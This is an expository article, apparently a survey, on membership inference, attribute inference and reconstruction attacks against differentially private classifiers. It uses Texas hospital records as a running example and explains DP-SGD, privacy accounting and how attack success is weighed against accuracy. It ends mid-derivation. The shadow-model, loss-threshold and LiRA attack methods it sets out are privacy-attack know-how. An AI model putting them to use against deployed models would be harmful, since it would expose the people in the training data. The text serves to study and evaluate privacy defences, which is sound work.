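# Membership Inference and Reconstruction Attacks on Differentially Private Classifiers, and How Privacy Is Weighed against Accuracy

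## Private training and the attacks used to test it

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into classes. The examples are often records about people, and the finished classifier can reveal more about those people than its owner intended. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the result of a computation. Training a classifier under that limit requires adding random noise, which usually makes the classifier less accurate on cases it has not seen. To test how much protection this training gives, researchers attack the finished classifier. Membership inference attacks try to determine whose records it learned from, and reconstruction attacks try to recover the records themselves. Researchers then compare the attacks' success with the accuracy lost.

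A hospital might train a classifier on its patients' records and let outsiders query it. Hospital records have become a standard test case for this situation. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, used 67,330 records of hospital stays that the state of Texas had released, each with 6,170 yes/no features. The features cover causes of injury (such as drug misuse), diagnoses (such as schizophrenia or illegal abortion), procedures, age, race and length of stay. The classifier predicts which of the 100 most frequent procedures was the patient's main one.

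What could an attacker get out of it?

- With membership inference, the attacker already holds a patient's record and finds out whether it was in the training data. This sounds harmless, since the attacker has the record anyway. But if the hospital trained only on patients with one infectious disease, an example that Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, use, then membership gives away the infection.
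- With attribute inference, the attacker knows part of the record, say age, sex and hospital, and fills in the diagnosis.
- With reconstruction, the attacker recovers the whole record.
- With model inversion, the attacker learns what a typical patient in some class looks like, which is a different and usually much milder thing.

If a classifier learns a real correlation between a visible trait and a genetic disposition to some disease, anyone can use that correlation to infer something about everybody with the trait, including people whose records were not in the training data. Any useful model allows such inferences, and no defence can stop them. Shokri and colleagues therefore count as leakage only what a model reveals about its training members beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

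### What ε and δ limit

Differential privacy draws the line in the same place. Call the training procedure $M$; it is random, because of the noise. Call two datasets $D$ and $D'$ neighbours if they differ in one record. The procedure is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set $S$ of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

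This means that training would produce any given classifier with nearly the same probability if this one patient's record were left out. The factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ limits how much the two probabilities can differ. At ε = 0.1 they can differ by about 11%, and at ε = 1 by a factor of 2.7. At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which guarantees a patient almost nothing. Yet *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a guide for practitioners, reports that practitioners usually accept any ε up to 10 in deep learning, while ε typically stays below 1 for simple database statistics. A main purpose of the attacks is to test whether a real attacker can get anywhere near that factor of 22,000.

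The parameter δ is a small allowance for failure. In the worst case, the procedure fully reveals each patient's record with probability δ, so the expected number of exposed records among $n$ patients is $\delta n$. With 10,000 patients and δ = 10⁻⁵, the expected number is 0.1. The usual advice is therefore to keep δ well below $1/n$.

The formula does not define what counts as a record. In the Texas data a record is one hospital stay, so a patient with five stays has five records, and a per-record guarantee protects each stay separately. The guarantee for the whole patient is weaker. If one person can supply up to $k$ records, ε grows to $k\varepsilon$ and δ to $k e^{k\varepsilon}\delta$. Ponomareva and colleagues give an example with 20 records per person, ε = 2 and an extremely small δ of 10⁻²⁴, where the per-person guarantee is ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The alternative is to treat everything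 from one person as a single record, which requires a different training method.

A second choice is whether neighbours differ because a record was added or removed, or because one record was replaced with another. Most software assumes add/remove. If an attacker already knows that a woman was a patient and wants her diagnosis, the relevant comparison is between her record and the same record with another diagnosis, which is a replacement. Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Membership*, point out that an add/remove guarantee still covers this case, but only with up to twice the ε, and with δ multiplied by $1 + e^{\varepsilon}$. At ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this general conversion gives ε = 16 and δ = 0.03, a far larger δ than anyone would choose. Accounting directly for replacement gives a tighter figure for the standard training method. The paper's attacks on trained models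 extracted more information than the add/remove figure allows, but stayed within the replacement figure.

### One step of DP-SGD

The usual way to train a neural network is stochastic gradient descent. The trainer takes a random batch of records, computes for each one the gradient (the direction in which to move the weights so as to change the error on that record fastest), moves the weights a little way against the average, and repeats this many times. DP-SGD, the standard private version, changes what happens between the gradients and the move:

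1. Each record enters the batch at random, with some small probability $q$.
2. The trainer computes the gradient for every record in the batch separately.
3. Any gradient longer than a limit $C$ shrinks to length $C$; shorter ones stay as they are. With $C = 3$, a gradient of length 12 keeps its direction and loses three quarters of its length.
4. The trainer sums these clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every coordinate. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
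5. The trainer divides by the expected batch size $|B|$, scales by the learning rate η, and updates the weights.

In one line:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \frac{\eta}{|B|}\Big[\sum_{z \in B_t} \mathrm{clip}\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_t; z), C\big) + Z_t\Big], \qquad Z_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I).$$

The privacy guarantee requires both clipping and noise. Without clipping, one unusual patient could produce a gradient too large for any fixed amount of noise to hide. Clipping ensures that adding or removing a patient changes the sum of the gradients by at most $C$, and the added noise has standard deviation $\sigma C$. Demelius, Kern and Trügler (2023), in *Recent Advances of Differential Privacy in Centralized Deep Learning*, warn against confusing this with the clipping sometimes used to stabilize ordinary training, which shrinks the gradient of the whole batch and so doesn't limit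 any single record's contribution. Both operations reduce accuracy, because clipping distorts the gradients of unusual records and the noise obscures the contribution of every record.

### How the loss adds up

A training run takes many steps over the same data, and each step leaks a little more information about it. An accountant is the formula or software that totals this leakage. The simplest accountant adds up the ε's and the δ's of all the steps, which gives a valid bound but one much looser than necessary.

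A small worked case shows how wasteful. Take 100 steps, each on the full dataset, with σ = 20 and a total δ of 10⁻⁵. Give each step a δ of 10⁻⁷. The textbook formula for Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}/\sigma$, then yields about 0.286 per step, and plain addition gives ε ≈ 28.6 for the run. Rényi accounting, which Bernau (2022), in *Improved Usability of Differential Privacy in Machine Learning*, sets out, measures the distance between the two output distributions differently, with an adjustable parameter α > 1. One step costs $\alpha/(2\sigma^2)$. The trainer adds these costs over the $T$ steps and converts to ε only once, at the end:

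$$\varepsilon = \frac{T\alpha}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\alpha - 1}.$$

The formula holds for every α, so the trainer picks the one that gives the smallest ε. Here α ≈ 10.6 gives ε ≈ 2.5. The noise and the classifier are unchanged, and the lower figure comes only from tighter accounting. In practice each step uses a random batch, so most steps leave out any given patient, which lowers ε further. Pradhan and colleagues note that industry and academia have since adopted numerical accountants, which track the whole distribution of the privacy loss and give even tighter figures. An ε from an older paper may overstate the possible leakage because it was calculated with a cruder accountant.

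Even when the privacy accounting is exact, the bound can be loose for another reason. Differential privacy survives post-processing, meaning that no computation on a private result can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the data again. The weights at each step depend on the data only through the noisy gradients so far, so protecting the gradients is enough. As Ponomareva and colleagues stress, the usual analysis of DP-SGD therefore covers an attacker who sees every noisy gradient, even when the hospital publishes only the final model. An attacker who sees less may well learn less than ε permits.

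### Randomising records before collection

The training described so far uses central differential privacy, in which the hospital holds the raw records and adds the noise, so patients have to trust it. In local differential privacy, each record is randomised before anyone collects it. Training uses only the randomised records, so it can use an ordinary algorithm.

The classic randomiser for a yes/no question is randomised response. With probability one half, the patient gives the true answer. Otherwise the patient flips a fair coin and reports whatever it shows. Someone whose true answer is "yes" therefore reports "yes" with probability 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, and someone whose true answer is "no" reports "yes" with probability 0.25. The ratio is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1. Bernau, Grassal and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Differentially Private Deep Learning with Membership Inference*, give the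 general rule for keeping the true bit with probability ρ:

$$\varepsilon = \ln\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/2}{(1-\rho)/2}.$$

No single report proves whether its sender has the condition, but anyone can use the totals to estimate the share $p$ of patients who do, because the expected share of "yes" reports is $0.25 + 0.5p$.

When a record has many features, its total ε under local randomisation can be very large. Each randomised answer has its own ε, and because the features may be correlated, the guarantee for the whole record is the sum. A Texas record has 6,170 bits, so randomising each one with two fair coins gives a total of 6,170 × ln 3, or about 6,800. To hold the whole record to ε = 10, each bit would have to be reported truthfully with probability 0.5004, which is hardly distinguishable from a coin flip. Local ε values therefore tend to be much larger than central ones. Bernau and colleagues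 argue that comparing the two numbers directly will mislead data scientists, and they instead compare the methods by what an attack achieves against each.

Local privacy is also a stronger requirement. An attacker may see the randomised version of one patient's record before it is combined with anyone else's, and any two possible records, however different, must still be hard to tell apart after randomisation. Ponomareva and colleagues expect local privacy to reduce accuracy much more than central privacy does on the same problem.

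### Membership inference as a game

To measure an attack, one needs to say exactly what the attacker gets and what counts as winning. The usual device, which comes from cryptography, is a game between a trainer and an attacker. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, wrote down the version that most later work starts from:

1. The trainer draws $n$ records from a population and trains the classifier on them.
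2. The trainer flips a fair coin.
3. On heads, the trainer picks one of the training records at random. On tails, the trainer draws a fresh record from the population.
4. The attacker receives the record and access to the classifier, knows $n$ and the population, and guesses how the coin fell.

Blind guessing wins half the time, and the attacker's advantage is a rescaled measure of how much better than that the attacker does.

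Step 3 draws the non-member from the whole population. Some papers instead draw it from the people outside the training set, and Salem and colleagues show how this can go wrong. Suppose one record makes up half of all draws from the population. That record is almost certainly in the training set, so it almost never appears as a non-member. An attacker who answers "member" exactly when it appears gains an advantage of nearly one half without looking at the classifier. Drawing from the whole population removes this advantage.

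The games also differ in who picks the record. In the game above, the record is drawn at random, so the result describes the average patient. A patient with a rare combination of diagnoses may be far easier to spot, and the average hides that. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) distinguishes four games: one for an average model and record, one for a fixed model, one for a fixed record, and one for a worst-case record together with a worst-case dataset. At the extreme, the attacker chooses the dataset and both candidate records, and has to tell which of the two the trainer used. Differential privacy, by definition, limits how well any attacker can do in that game, which is why proved limits on membership inference exist.

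### The shadow-model attack

Shokri and colleagues developed the first membership inference attack that worked on classifiers. The attacker only needs to be able to query the target model, the classifier under attack. A model behaves a bit differently on records it was trained on (it is often more confident about them, for example), and the attacker can learn to recognize this difference by training similar models.

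1. The attacker gathers data resembling the target's training data. Real records from the same population are best. Failing that, the attacker can sample each feature from known statistics, or start from random records and alter them until the target classifies them with high confidence.
2. On such data the attacker trains several shadow models, in the same way as the target or on the same commercial service. Shokri and colleagues used 10 for the hospital data and up to 100 elsewhere.
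3. The attacker queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of records it has never seen, and labels the outputs "in" and "out". Each output is a list of probabilities, one per class.
4. From these labelled outputs the attacker trains an attack model for each class, which for the hospital data makes 100 of them.
5. Finally the attacker queries the target with the patient's record, and hands the output to the attack model for that record's class.

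Shokri and colleagues also trained their own neural network on the hospital data and tested the attack on a pool of records, half of them from the network's training set. The attack was right 83% of the time, while the network's own accuracy on unseen patients was 55%. When the network gave only its top class, without probabilities, the attack was still right 73% of the time. On census data with only two classes, where the target model did as well on new records as on its training records, the attack was no better than guessing. Overfitting, the gap between a model's performance on training records and new ones, explains much of the difference but not all of it, since models from different commercial services leaked different amounts even when they overfitted similarly.

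None of these targets had any formal privacy protection. In the same experiments, a standard penalty on large weights, at a moderate setting, cut the attack's accuracy on the hospital network from 83% to 66%, while the network's accuracy on unseen patients rose from 55% to 56%. A penalty five times stronger cut the attack's accuracy to 52% but also lowered the network's accuracy to 35%. Some of the leakage can therefore be removed without losing accuracy, so any accuracy lost to private training has to be justified by how much it reduces the remaining leakage.

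*ML-Leaks* (2018) later reduced the computation needed by using a single shadow model, and then dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the target's structure. Strong attacks still usually use many shadow models, because the attacker has to measure how much outputs vary with the random choice of training data. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) describes the computation required as a real obstacle for large models. When the target is trained with DP-SGD, the attack works best if the shadow models are trained with it too. Bernau and colleagues give their attacker the target's ε and δ and withhold only the random seed.

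### Reconstruction is not model inversion

In a reconstruction attack, the attacker recovers a training record, exactly or approximately. The most studied form assumes that the attacker already knows a great deal. In *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries*, Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) consider an attacker who knows every training record except one and tries to recover the missing one. For simple models such as logistic regression, the attacker can compute the missing record with a formula. For neural networks, the attacker trains a second network that takes the target's weights as input and outputs the missing record.

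Model inversion searches for an input that the classifier assigns to a chosen class with high confidence. Shokri and colleagues ran it on an image classifier with classes such as "truck" and "frog" and got blurs that matched no training image and that a person could not recognise. For a hospital's hip-replacement class, it would probably produce something like an average hip-replacement patient. The best-known successes of model inversion came from face recognition, where each class is one person, so the class average is a recognisable face. In another well-known case, the attacker infers a patient's genotype from a model that recommends drug doses. Inversion was only about 4% more accurate for people in the training data than for people whose records the model had never seen, so the attack mostly exploited a general medical relationship between genotype and dose.

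Papers use the term "model inversion" inconsistently, as Demelius and colleagues note. Salem and colleagues separate attribute inference, which targets members of the training set, from model inversion, which targets anyone in the population. Demelius and colleagues classify the recovery of one member's attribute as model inversion. The meaning of a claim that a defence stops "model inversion" therefore depends on what the attacker was trying to recover.

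### What the attacker knows

Attacks also differ in the information and access the attacker has, and the same ε can look very safe against one attacker and barely adequate against another.

- An attacker with the output only, or black-box attacker, sends in records and reads the answers, as with a model behind a web service. The answers may be full lists of probabilities or just the top class.
- An attacker with the final weights has the model itself, for instance because the hospital put it on patients' phones. This attacker can compute the model's error and gradient on any record. In the version that Bernau and colleagues use, the attacker also knows half of the true members already, and so can train an attack model without any shadow models.
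- An attacker with all the updates has watched the whole training run. This can happen when several parties train together and pass half-finished models around. It is also the attacker that the standard accounting for DP-SGD assumes.
- An attacker with all the other records, or informed adversary, knows every training record except the target's. This is knowledge about the data and not about the model, so it can go with any of the kinds of access above.

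Most authors call any attacker who has the model's weights "white-box". Pradhan and colleagues use the term only for an attacker who also sees the intermediate models, and they call one who sees only the final model a "hidden-state" attacker. Two white-box results may therefore assume quite different levels of access.

An informed adversary knows every training record except one. Hardly anyone will ever know that much about a hospital's records, but the informed adversary matters because the differential privacy guarantee holds even in that case. The definition compares two datasets that are identical except for one record, and it places no limit on what the attacker knows about the rest. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend protecting raw data and partly trained models mainly by restricting who can see them. They consider differential privacy most useful for the final weights and the predictions,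 which a hospital may expose on purpose.

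## How attack success is scored and compared with accuracy

Researchers score an attack on a pool of records whose membership status they know. Suppose the pool holds the records of 1,000 hospital patients in the target model's training data and 1,000 patients outside it. Attack A flags 500 of the 2,000 as members, 300 of them correctly. Attack B flags only 21, but 20 of those are correct. Common scores differ on which attack is more dangerous.

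| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Members flagged, of 1,000 | 300 | 20 |
| Non-members flagged, of 1,000 | 200 | 1 |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 30% | 2% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 20% | 0.1% |
| Attack accuracy | 55% | 51% |
| Membership advantage | 0.10 | 0.019 |
| Precision if half the candidates are members | 60% | 95% |
| Precision if 10% are members | 14% | 69% |
| Precision if 1% are members | 1.5% | 17% |

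### Attack accuracy and membership advantage

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attack flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that it flags. Attack accuracy is the share of all 2,000 answers that are right. Attack A flags 300 members and passes over 800 non-members, so its accuracy is 55%. Attack B flags 20 members and passes over 999 non-members, so its accuracy is about 51%.

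Yeom and colleagues score their game by membership advantage, which is TPR minus FPR. When half the pool are members, advantage equals twice the accuracy minus one, so the two scores always rank attacks the same way. The 83% accuracy that Shokri and colleagues reached on the hospital data is an advantage of 0.66. Accuracy is misleading when the pool is unbalanced. If only 1% of the pool were members, an attacker who always answered "non-member" would be right 99% of the time.

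Both scores put A far ahead. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, object that such scores average over everybody. They compare two hypothetical attacks. The first identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest. The second is right 50.05% of the time about any given user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first does anyone real harm.

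### Precision when members are rare

Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of flagged records that really are members. In the balanced pool it is 60% for A and 95% for B. But the people an attacker wonders about are rarely half members. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, give the example of an epidemic, where the members are the patients a hospital admitted with symptoms and the non-members are the rest of the city. If π is the share of candidates who are members (the prior), then

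$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

If 1,000 of 100,000 candidates are members, A flags 300 members and 19,800 non-members, for a precision of about 1.5%. B flags 20 members and 99 non-members, for a precision of about 17%. Picking people at random would give 1%, so A's list is almost useless for identifying a patient, while B's could help narrow the search.

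Bayes' rule explains why the order flips. When an attack flags someone, the odds that this person is a member rise by a factor of TPR/FPR, which is 1.5 for A and 20 for B. Apart from δ, differential privacy limits this same factor. Advantage is the difference between the two rates. At a TPR of 30%, raising the FPR from 0.1% to 1% cuts the factor from 300 to 30 but lowers the advantage only from 0.299 to 0.29. In an extreme case worked out by Jayaraman and colleagues, with ε = 5, δ = 10⁻⁵, an FPR of 1% and 100 non-members for every member, the guarantee allows an advantage of up to 0.98, yet the precision cannot exceed about one half.

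B's 17% precision is uncertain because it rests on a single false positive among 1,000 non-members. The 95% confidence interval for the true FPR runs from about 0.003% to 0.56%, so the precision could be anywhere from 89% down to 3.5%. When members are rare, estimating precision reliably takes a very large number of non-members.

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, recomputed precision at a 10% prior for 61 attack-dataset pairs, and called an attack reliable if at least 95% of the records it flagged would be members. Only 16 pairs met this threshold, though some of the others failed because the original papers had not reported the rates needed for the calculation. For the attack of Shokri and colleagues on the hospital records, the review lists a TPR of 86% and an FPR of 38.6%. These rates give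 a precision of about 20% at a 10% prior and about 2% at a 1% prior.

Jebreel and colleagues set the bar at 95% so that a patient identified as a member could not plausibly deny it. Someone deciding whom to investigate further, or whom to quietly refuse insurance, might act on much weaker evidence.

The prior, meaning the proportion of examples that are members, is also a choice, and its true value is usually unknown. Carlini and colleagues therefore prefer to report the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR), which don't depend on the prior. Readers can then calculate precision for any prior they assume.

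### Thresholds, AUC and the low-FPR end

Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker flags the records whose score passes some threshold. The simplest such attack, due to Yeom and colleagues, uses the target's loss, which measures its error on the record. Low loss suggests a member. Loosening the threshold produces more flags and more false alarms. Plotting TPR against FPR for every threshold gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve, the AUC, equals the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

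The AUC doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it averages over all of them, including thresholds that no attacker would use. More than half of the area usually comes from FPRs above 50%. Carlini and colleagues show how an average can mislead. They trained a network on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, to 92% test accuracy, and ran the loss attack on it. The attack was right about 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack ranks as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. Among the 1% with the highest loss, every image was a non-member. The attack is good at recognising non-members but useless for finding members, and at an FPR of 0.1% its TPR was 0%.

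In real experiments, too, the attack with the higher AUC can find fewer members at a low FPR. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (Jebreel and Sánchez, 2026) compares an attack that applies one threshold to every record with LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. LiRA uses shadow models to estimate a model's output on a particular record with and without that record in training. Its "offline" version needs less compute because it trains only models without the record. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the one-threshold attack had an AUC of 0.60, and offline LiRA had 0.56. At an FPR of 0.1%, however, the one-threshold attack found 0.1% of the members, which is chance, while offline LiRA found 3.3%.

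Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the TPR at a fixed low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and plotting the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes, which expand the low-FPR region. Most recent work does some version of this. *LeakBoost* (2026) also reports a partial AUC, the area under only the low-FPR part of the curve, to avoid depending on a single point. By these standards, B is the more serious threat because it reaches a TPR of 2% at an FPR of 0.1%.

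A test set can be too small to measure the true positive rate (TPR) at a very low false positive rate (FPR). With 25,000 non-members, an FPR of 0.001% corresponds to a quarter of a record, so "TPR at 0.001% FPR" is actually the share of members identified before the first false positive.

The choice of threshold also affects an attack's measured success. Researchers usually set it using the target model's own members and non-members, which a real attacker cannot do. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it from shadow models, for a CIFAR-10 network they had trained with standard methods against overfitting. When the threshold was set for an FPR of 0.001%, the full version of LiRA had an actual FPR of 0.033% on average, and the rate varied widely between target models. Its precision was 100% at any prior when the threshold was fitted to the target model. With the shadow threshold, precision was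 90.9% at a 10% prior and 66.5% (standard deviation 35 points) at a 1% prior.

The most serious problem with a TPR over the whole pool is that it is still an average. Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, illustrate this with an absurd defence they call "name and shame". It publishes a 1 if one particular person is in the training data and a 0 if not, and reveals nothing about anyone else. That person has no privacy. Yet over a pool of 2,000 records, no attack's TPR can exceed its FPR by more than 1/2,000, and this limit shrinks as more safe records are added. A low dataset-wide TPR therefore doesn't show that any particular patient is safe, and researchers who want to know about the worst-off patients have to measure leakage on those patients' records alone.

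### Setting leakage beside test accuracy

A researcher can compare an attack score with the target model's test accuracy in several ways, each suited to a different question.

The most common plot shows test accuracy and attack success as two curves against ε. Readers can see from it whether there is a range of ε where the attack mostly fails and the classifier still works. The plot is much less useful for comparing methods, because the same ε can mean different things under local and central privacy. Even within DP-SGD, ε depends on batch size, dataset size and length of training as well as on the noise. In Bernau and colleagues' experiments, a noise multiplier of 0.5 gave an ε above 220 on the hospital records and 88 on shopping baskets.

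Accuracy can also be plotted directly against leakage, with one point for each trained model. This plot doesn't use ε, so it can include defences that have no ε, such as a penalty on large weights. It can't show how the points would move under a stronger attack, and they may not all move by the same amount.

A researcher can also fix the accuracy and compare only the leakage. Aerni and colleagues found that the evaluations of five defences with no privacy proof had not done this, and that none had compared its defence with a DP-SGD model above 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They tuned DP-SGD and all five defences to at least 88%. At that accuracy DP-SGD uses so little noise that its formal guarantee is meaningless, but it still leaked less than any of the five when the attacks were adapted to each defence and aimed at the most exposed records. This method tests only one level of accuracy, and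 the gap might look quite different at 70%, where DP-SGD can use far more noise.

One can also fix the leakage and compare accuracy, which suits someone who has decided how much risk is acceptable. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) proposes choosing the noise to meet a limit on attack success directly, without first choosing an ε. For the same limit on advantage, this takes less noise than standard calibration, so the classifier is more accurate. But equal advantage doesn't guarantee equal TPR at low FPR, and part of the accuracy gain comes from allowing a higher TPR there. With advantage capped at 0.5, the attacker's TPR at an FPR of 10% can be about 30 percentage points higher than standard calibration with δ = 10⁻⁵ would allow.

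### The ratio φ

Bernau and colleagues condense the comparison into one number. It divides the share of the attack's edge that privacy removes by the share of the classifier's edge that privacy costs:

$$\varphi = \frac{(\mathrm{AUC}_{0} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\varepsilon})\,/\,(\mathrm{AUC}_{0} - 0.5)}{(\mathrm{ACC}_{0} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\varepsilon})\,/\,(\mathrm{ACC}_{0} - \mathrm{ACC}_{\mathrm{chance}})}$$

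The subscript 0 marks the model without privacy, ε marks the private one, and chance accuracy is one divided by the number of classes. A φ above 1 means the attack lost a larger share of its advantage over chance than the classifier did. If accuracy stays level while the AUC falls, the ratio goes to infinity, so Bernau and colleagues cap it at 2. They also assign 2 whenever accuracy doesn't fall.

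In a later thesis, Bernau replaced the AUC in this formula with average precision. Average precision adds up the precision at each step as the threshold is loosened, weighted by the increase in TPR at that step. It emphasizes how many of the flagged records are members and how many members the attack catches. Random guessing still scores 0.5, but only when half the records in the pool are members. The φ in the 2020 paper and the φ in the 2022 thesis are therefore different quantities, even for the same model.

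*Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) includes an experiment whose figures can be used to try φ. The paper proposes a way to catch participants who tamper with a model that several organisations are training together, and it uses the experiment to show the drawbacks of differential privacy by comparison. The target is a small network with two hidden layers, trained on 10,000 stays from the Texas hospital records to predict one of the 100 procedures. The attack uses the target's loss. For each ε, the paper reports the best of six DP-SGD settings, averaged over three runs (two for the non-private network).

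Kuehne-Schlinkert does not compute φ. The last four columns of this table come from putting the paper's rounded averages into the formula, with chance accuracy at 1%.

| | AUC | Test accuracy | Attack's edge removed | Classifier's edge lost | φ before the cap | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.79 | 53% | | | | |
| ε = 8 | 0.55 | 42% | 83% | 21% | 3.9 | 2 |
| ε = 1 | 0.52 | 21% | 93% | 62% | 1.5 | 1.5 |

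At ε = 8, for example, the AUC falls by 0.24 out of a possible 0.29, and accuracy falls by 11 points out of a possible 52. Because of rounding in the published figures alone, the uncapped ratio could be between about 3.5 and 4.4.

Both private classifiers score well on φ. The classifier at ε = 1 scores 1.5, even though it gets the procedure right for only one patient in five, compared with more than half for the non-private one. Going from ε = 8 to ε = 1 removes a further 10% of the attack's original edge and a further 40% of the classifier's, a ratio of about 0.26 for that step alone. The φ at ε = 1 is still high because it averages this step with the much better one from no privacy to ε = 8, where most of the benefit came.

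The scale also has the odd property that a useless classifier breaks even, with a φ of exactly 1. A classifier that gives every patient the same answer reveals nothing about its members, so the attack loses all of its edge over chance. If the classifier's accuracy is also at chance, it has lost all of its own edge, and the two losses are equal. More generally, once the attack is at chance, φ is one divided by the share of the classifier's edge that has been lost, so a φ of 1.5 at that point means that the classifier has lost two thirds of its edge.

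At the other end, the cap discards information. Jebreel and Sánchez trained regularised CIFAR-10 networks without differential privacy, which the formula doesn't require. Ordinary measures against overfitting raised test accuracy from 93.6% to 94.1% and cut LiRA's AUC from 0.76 to 0.66. Starting from a network already trained on other images raised accuracy to 97.0% and cut the AUC to 0.57. Accuracy rose both times, so both networks get a φ of 2, although the second leaks noticeably less and is more accurate.

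If the non-private model in a φ calculation was trained without measures against overfitting, φ includes reductions in leakage that a simpler method, such as a moderate weight penalty, would have achieved without differential privacy.

The AUC in the formula also does not show how the risk is spread across members. An attacker would get an AUC of 0.55 by identifying a tenth of the members almost with certainty and guessing about everyone else, since 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, but a slight advantage spread over all members would give the same AUC. With 10,000 members, the first case exposes 1,000 patients, while in the second no one could name any member with confidence. A guarantee of ε = 8 is too loose to rule out the first case. The loss attack tends to produce the second pattern, as the CIFAR-10 example showed, but a stronger attack might not. Kuehne-Schlinkert gives no TPR at a low FPR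 for the hospital records. For LiRA against a non-private classifier on the same data, the review by Jebreel and colleagues lists a TPR of 33% at an FPR of 0.1%.

In the Texas results, this network lost 11 points of accuracy at ε = 8, and a simple attack lost most of its advantage. Lowering ε to 1 reduced accuracy by another 21 points and added very little protection against that attack. Someone who needs protection from stronger attackers may still want the smaller ε, but φ cannot reflect that need.

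### What test accuracy leaves out

The problems so far concern attack success. Test accuracy also has problems, although it looks simpler. The first is deciding what level of accuracy counts as useless.

φ measures accuracy from uniform guessing, and a classifier can beat uniform guessing without having learned anything about individual records, just by always naming the largest class. In the data of Bernau and colleagues on researchers' collaboration networks, there are three fields to choose from, so uniform guessing scores 33%. Under heavy noise the network assigned everyone to the largest field and scored 52%. Suppose a classifier on those data fell from 70% to 52%. Measured from 33%, it has lost half of its edge. Measured from 52%, it has lost everything. The same fall in the attack's AUC would give a φ twice as high under the 33% baseline.

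For the Texas records, the choice of baseline matters little. In Bernau's plot of class sizes, the largest class has roughly 3,000 of the 67,330 stays, so always guessing that class would be right about 4.5% of the time instead of 1%. Using 4.5% as the baseline lowers the uncapped φ from 3.9 to about 3.6 at ε = 8, and from 1.5 to 1.4 at ε = 1.

The best achievable accuracy matters as much as the worst when judging a classifier. An accuracy of 53% is close to the highest test accuracy that Jebreel and colleagues list for the Texas records, 57%, but far below the best on CIFAR-10, which exceeds 99%. Of the 50 attack and dataset pairings for which they could make this comparison, only 12 involved a classifier within 5% of the best known accuracy. Nobody would deploy most of the other classifiers, so their accuracy and leakage are poor guides to those of a real system.

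Test accuracy is also an average over patients, with the same weakness as an average attack score. A procedure that accounts for 500 of the 67,330 Texas stays makes up 0.7% of the data, so a private classifier could get all those patients wrong and lose less than one point of test accuracy. DP-SGD may well cause such losses, since clipping affects unusual records most and the noise can drown out a small group. Jebreel and colleagues warn that in health care even a 1% drop in performance can have serious consequences, particularly for diagnosing rare diseases. Checking for these losses requires measuring accuracy for each class or group of patients.

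The last gap is that the reported ε may not cover the tuning behind the reported accuracy. Kuehne-Schlinkert trained DP-SGD with three learning rates and two training lengths for each ε and kept the best of the six runs. Some tuning is necessary, because badly tuned DP-SGD makes privacy seem to reduce accuracy more than it does, as Aerni and colleagues complain of earlier comparisons. But all six runs use the private records, and the choice among them depends on all six results. The reported ε covers only the chosen run, and Kuehne-Schlinkert mentions no additional privacy accounting for the search. Simply adding the ε values of six runs at ε = 8 gives a total of 48. A tighter accounting method would give a much lower total, though generally still above 8. Tuning on similar public data, if such data exist, avoids this additional privacy loss.

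The omission makes accuracy look better for a given ε. It doesn't change the measured AUC, because the attacker in these experiments sees only the selected model, not the other five.

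## What theory guarantees against membership inference

Differential privacy limits every membership inference attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The limit takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose an attacker looks at the hospital's classifier and has to decide whether one patient's record was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of classifiers for which this attacker answers "member". If the record was in the data, training produces a classifier in $S$ with probability TPR, and if it was not, with probability FPR. The two possible datasets are neighbours, so the definition gives

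$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{FPR} + \delta.$$

The definition also holds with the two datasets swapped, and for the classifiers outside $S$, so

$$1 - \mathrm{FPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}(1 - \mathrm{TPR}) + \delta.$$

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, add these two inequalities and solve for the membership advantage:

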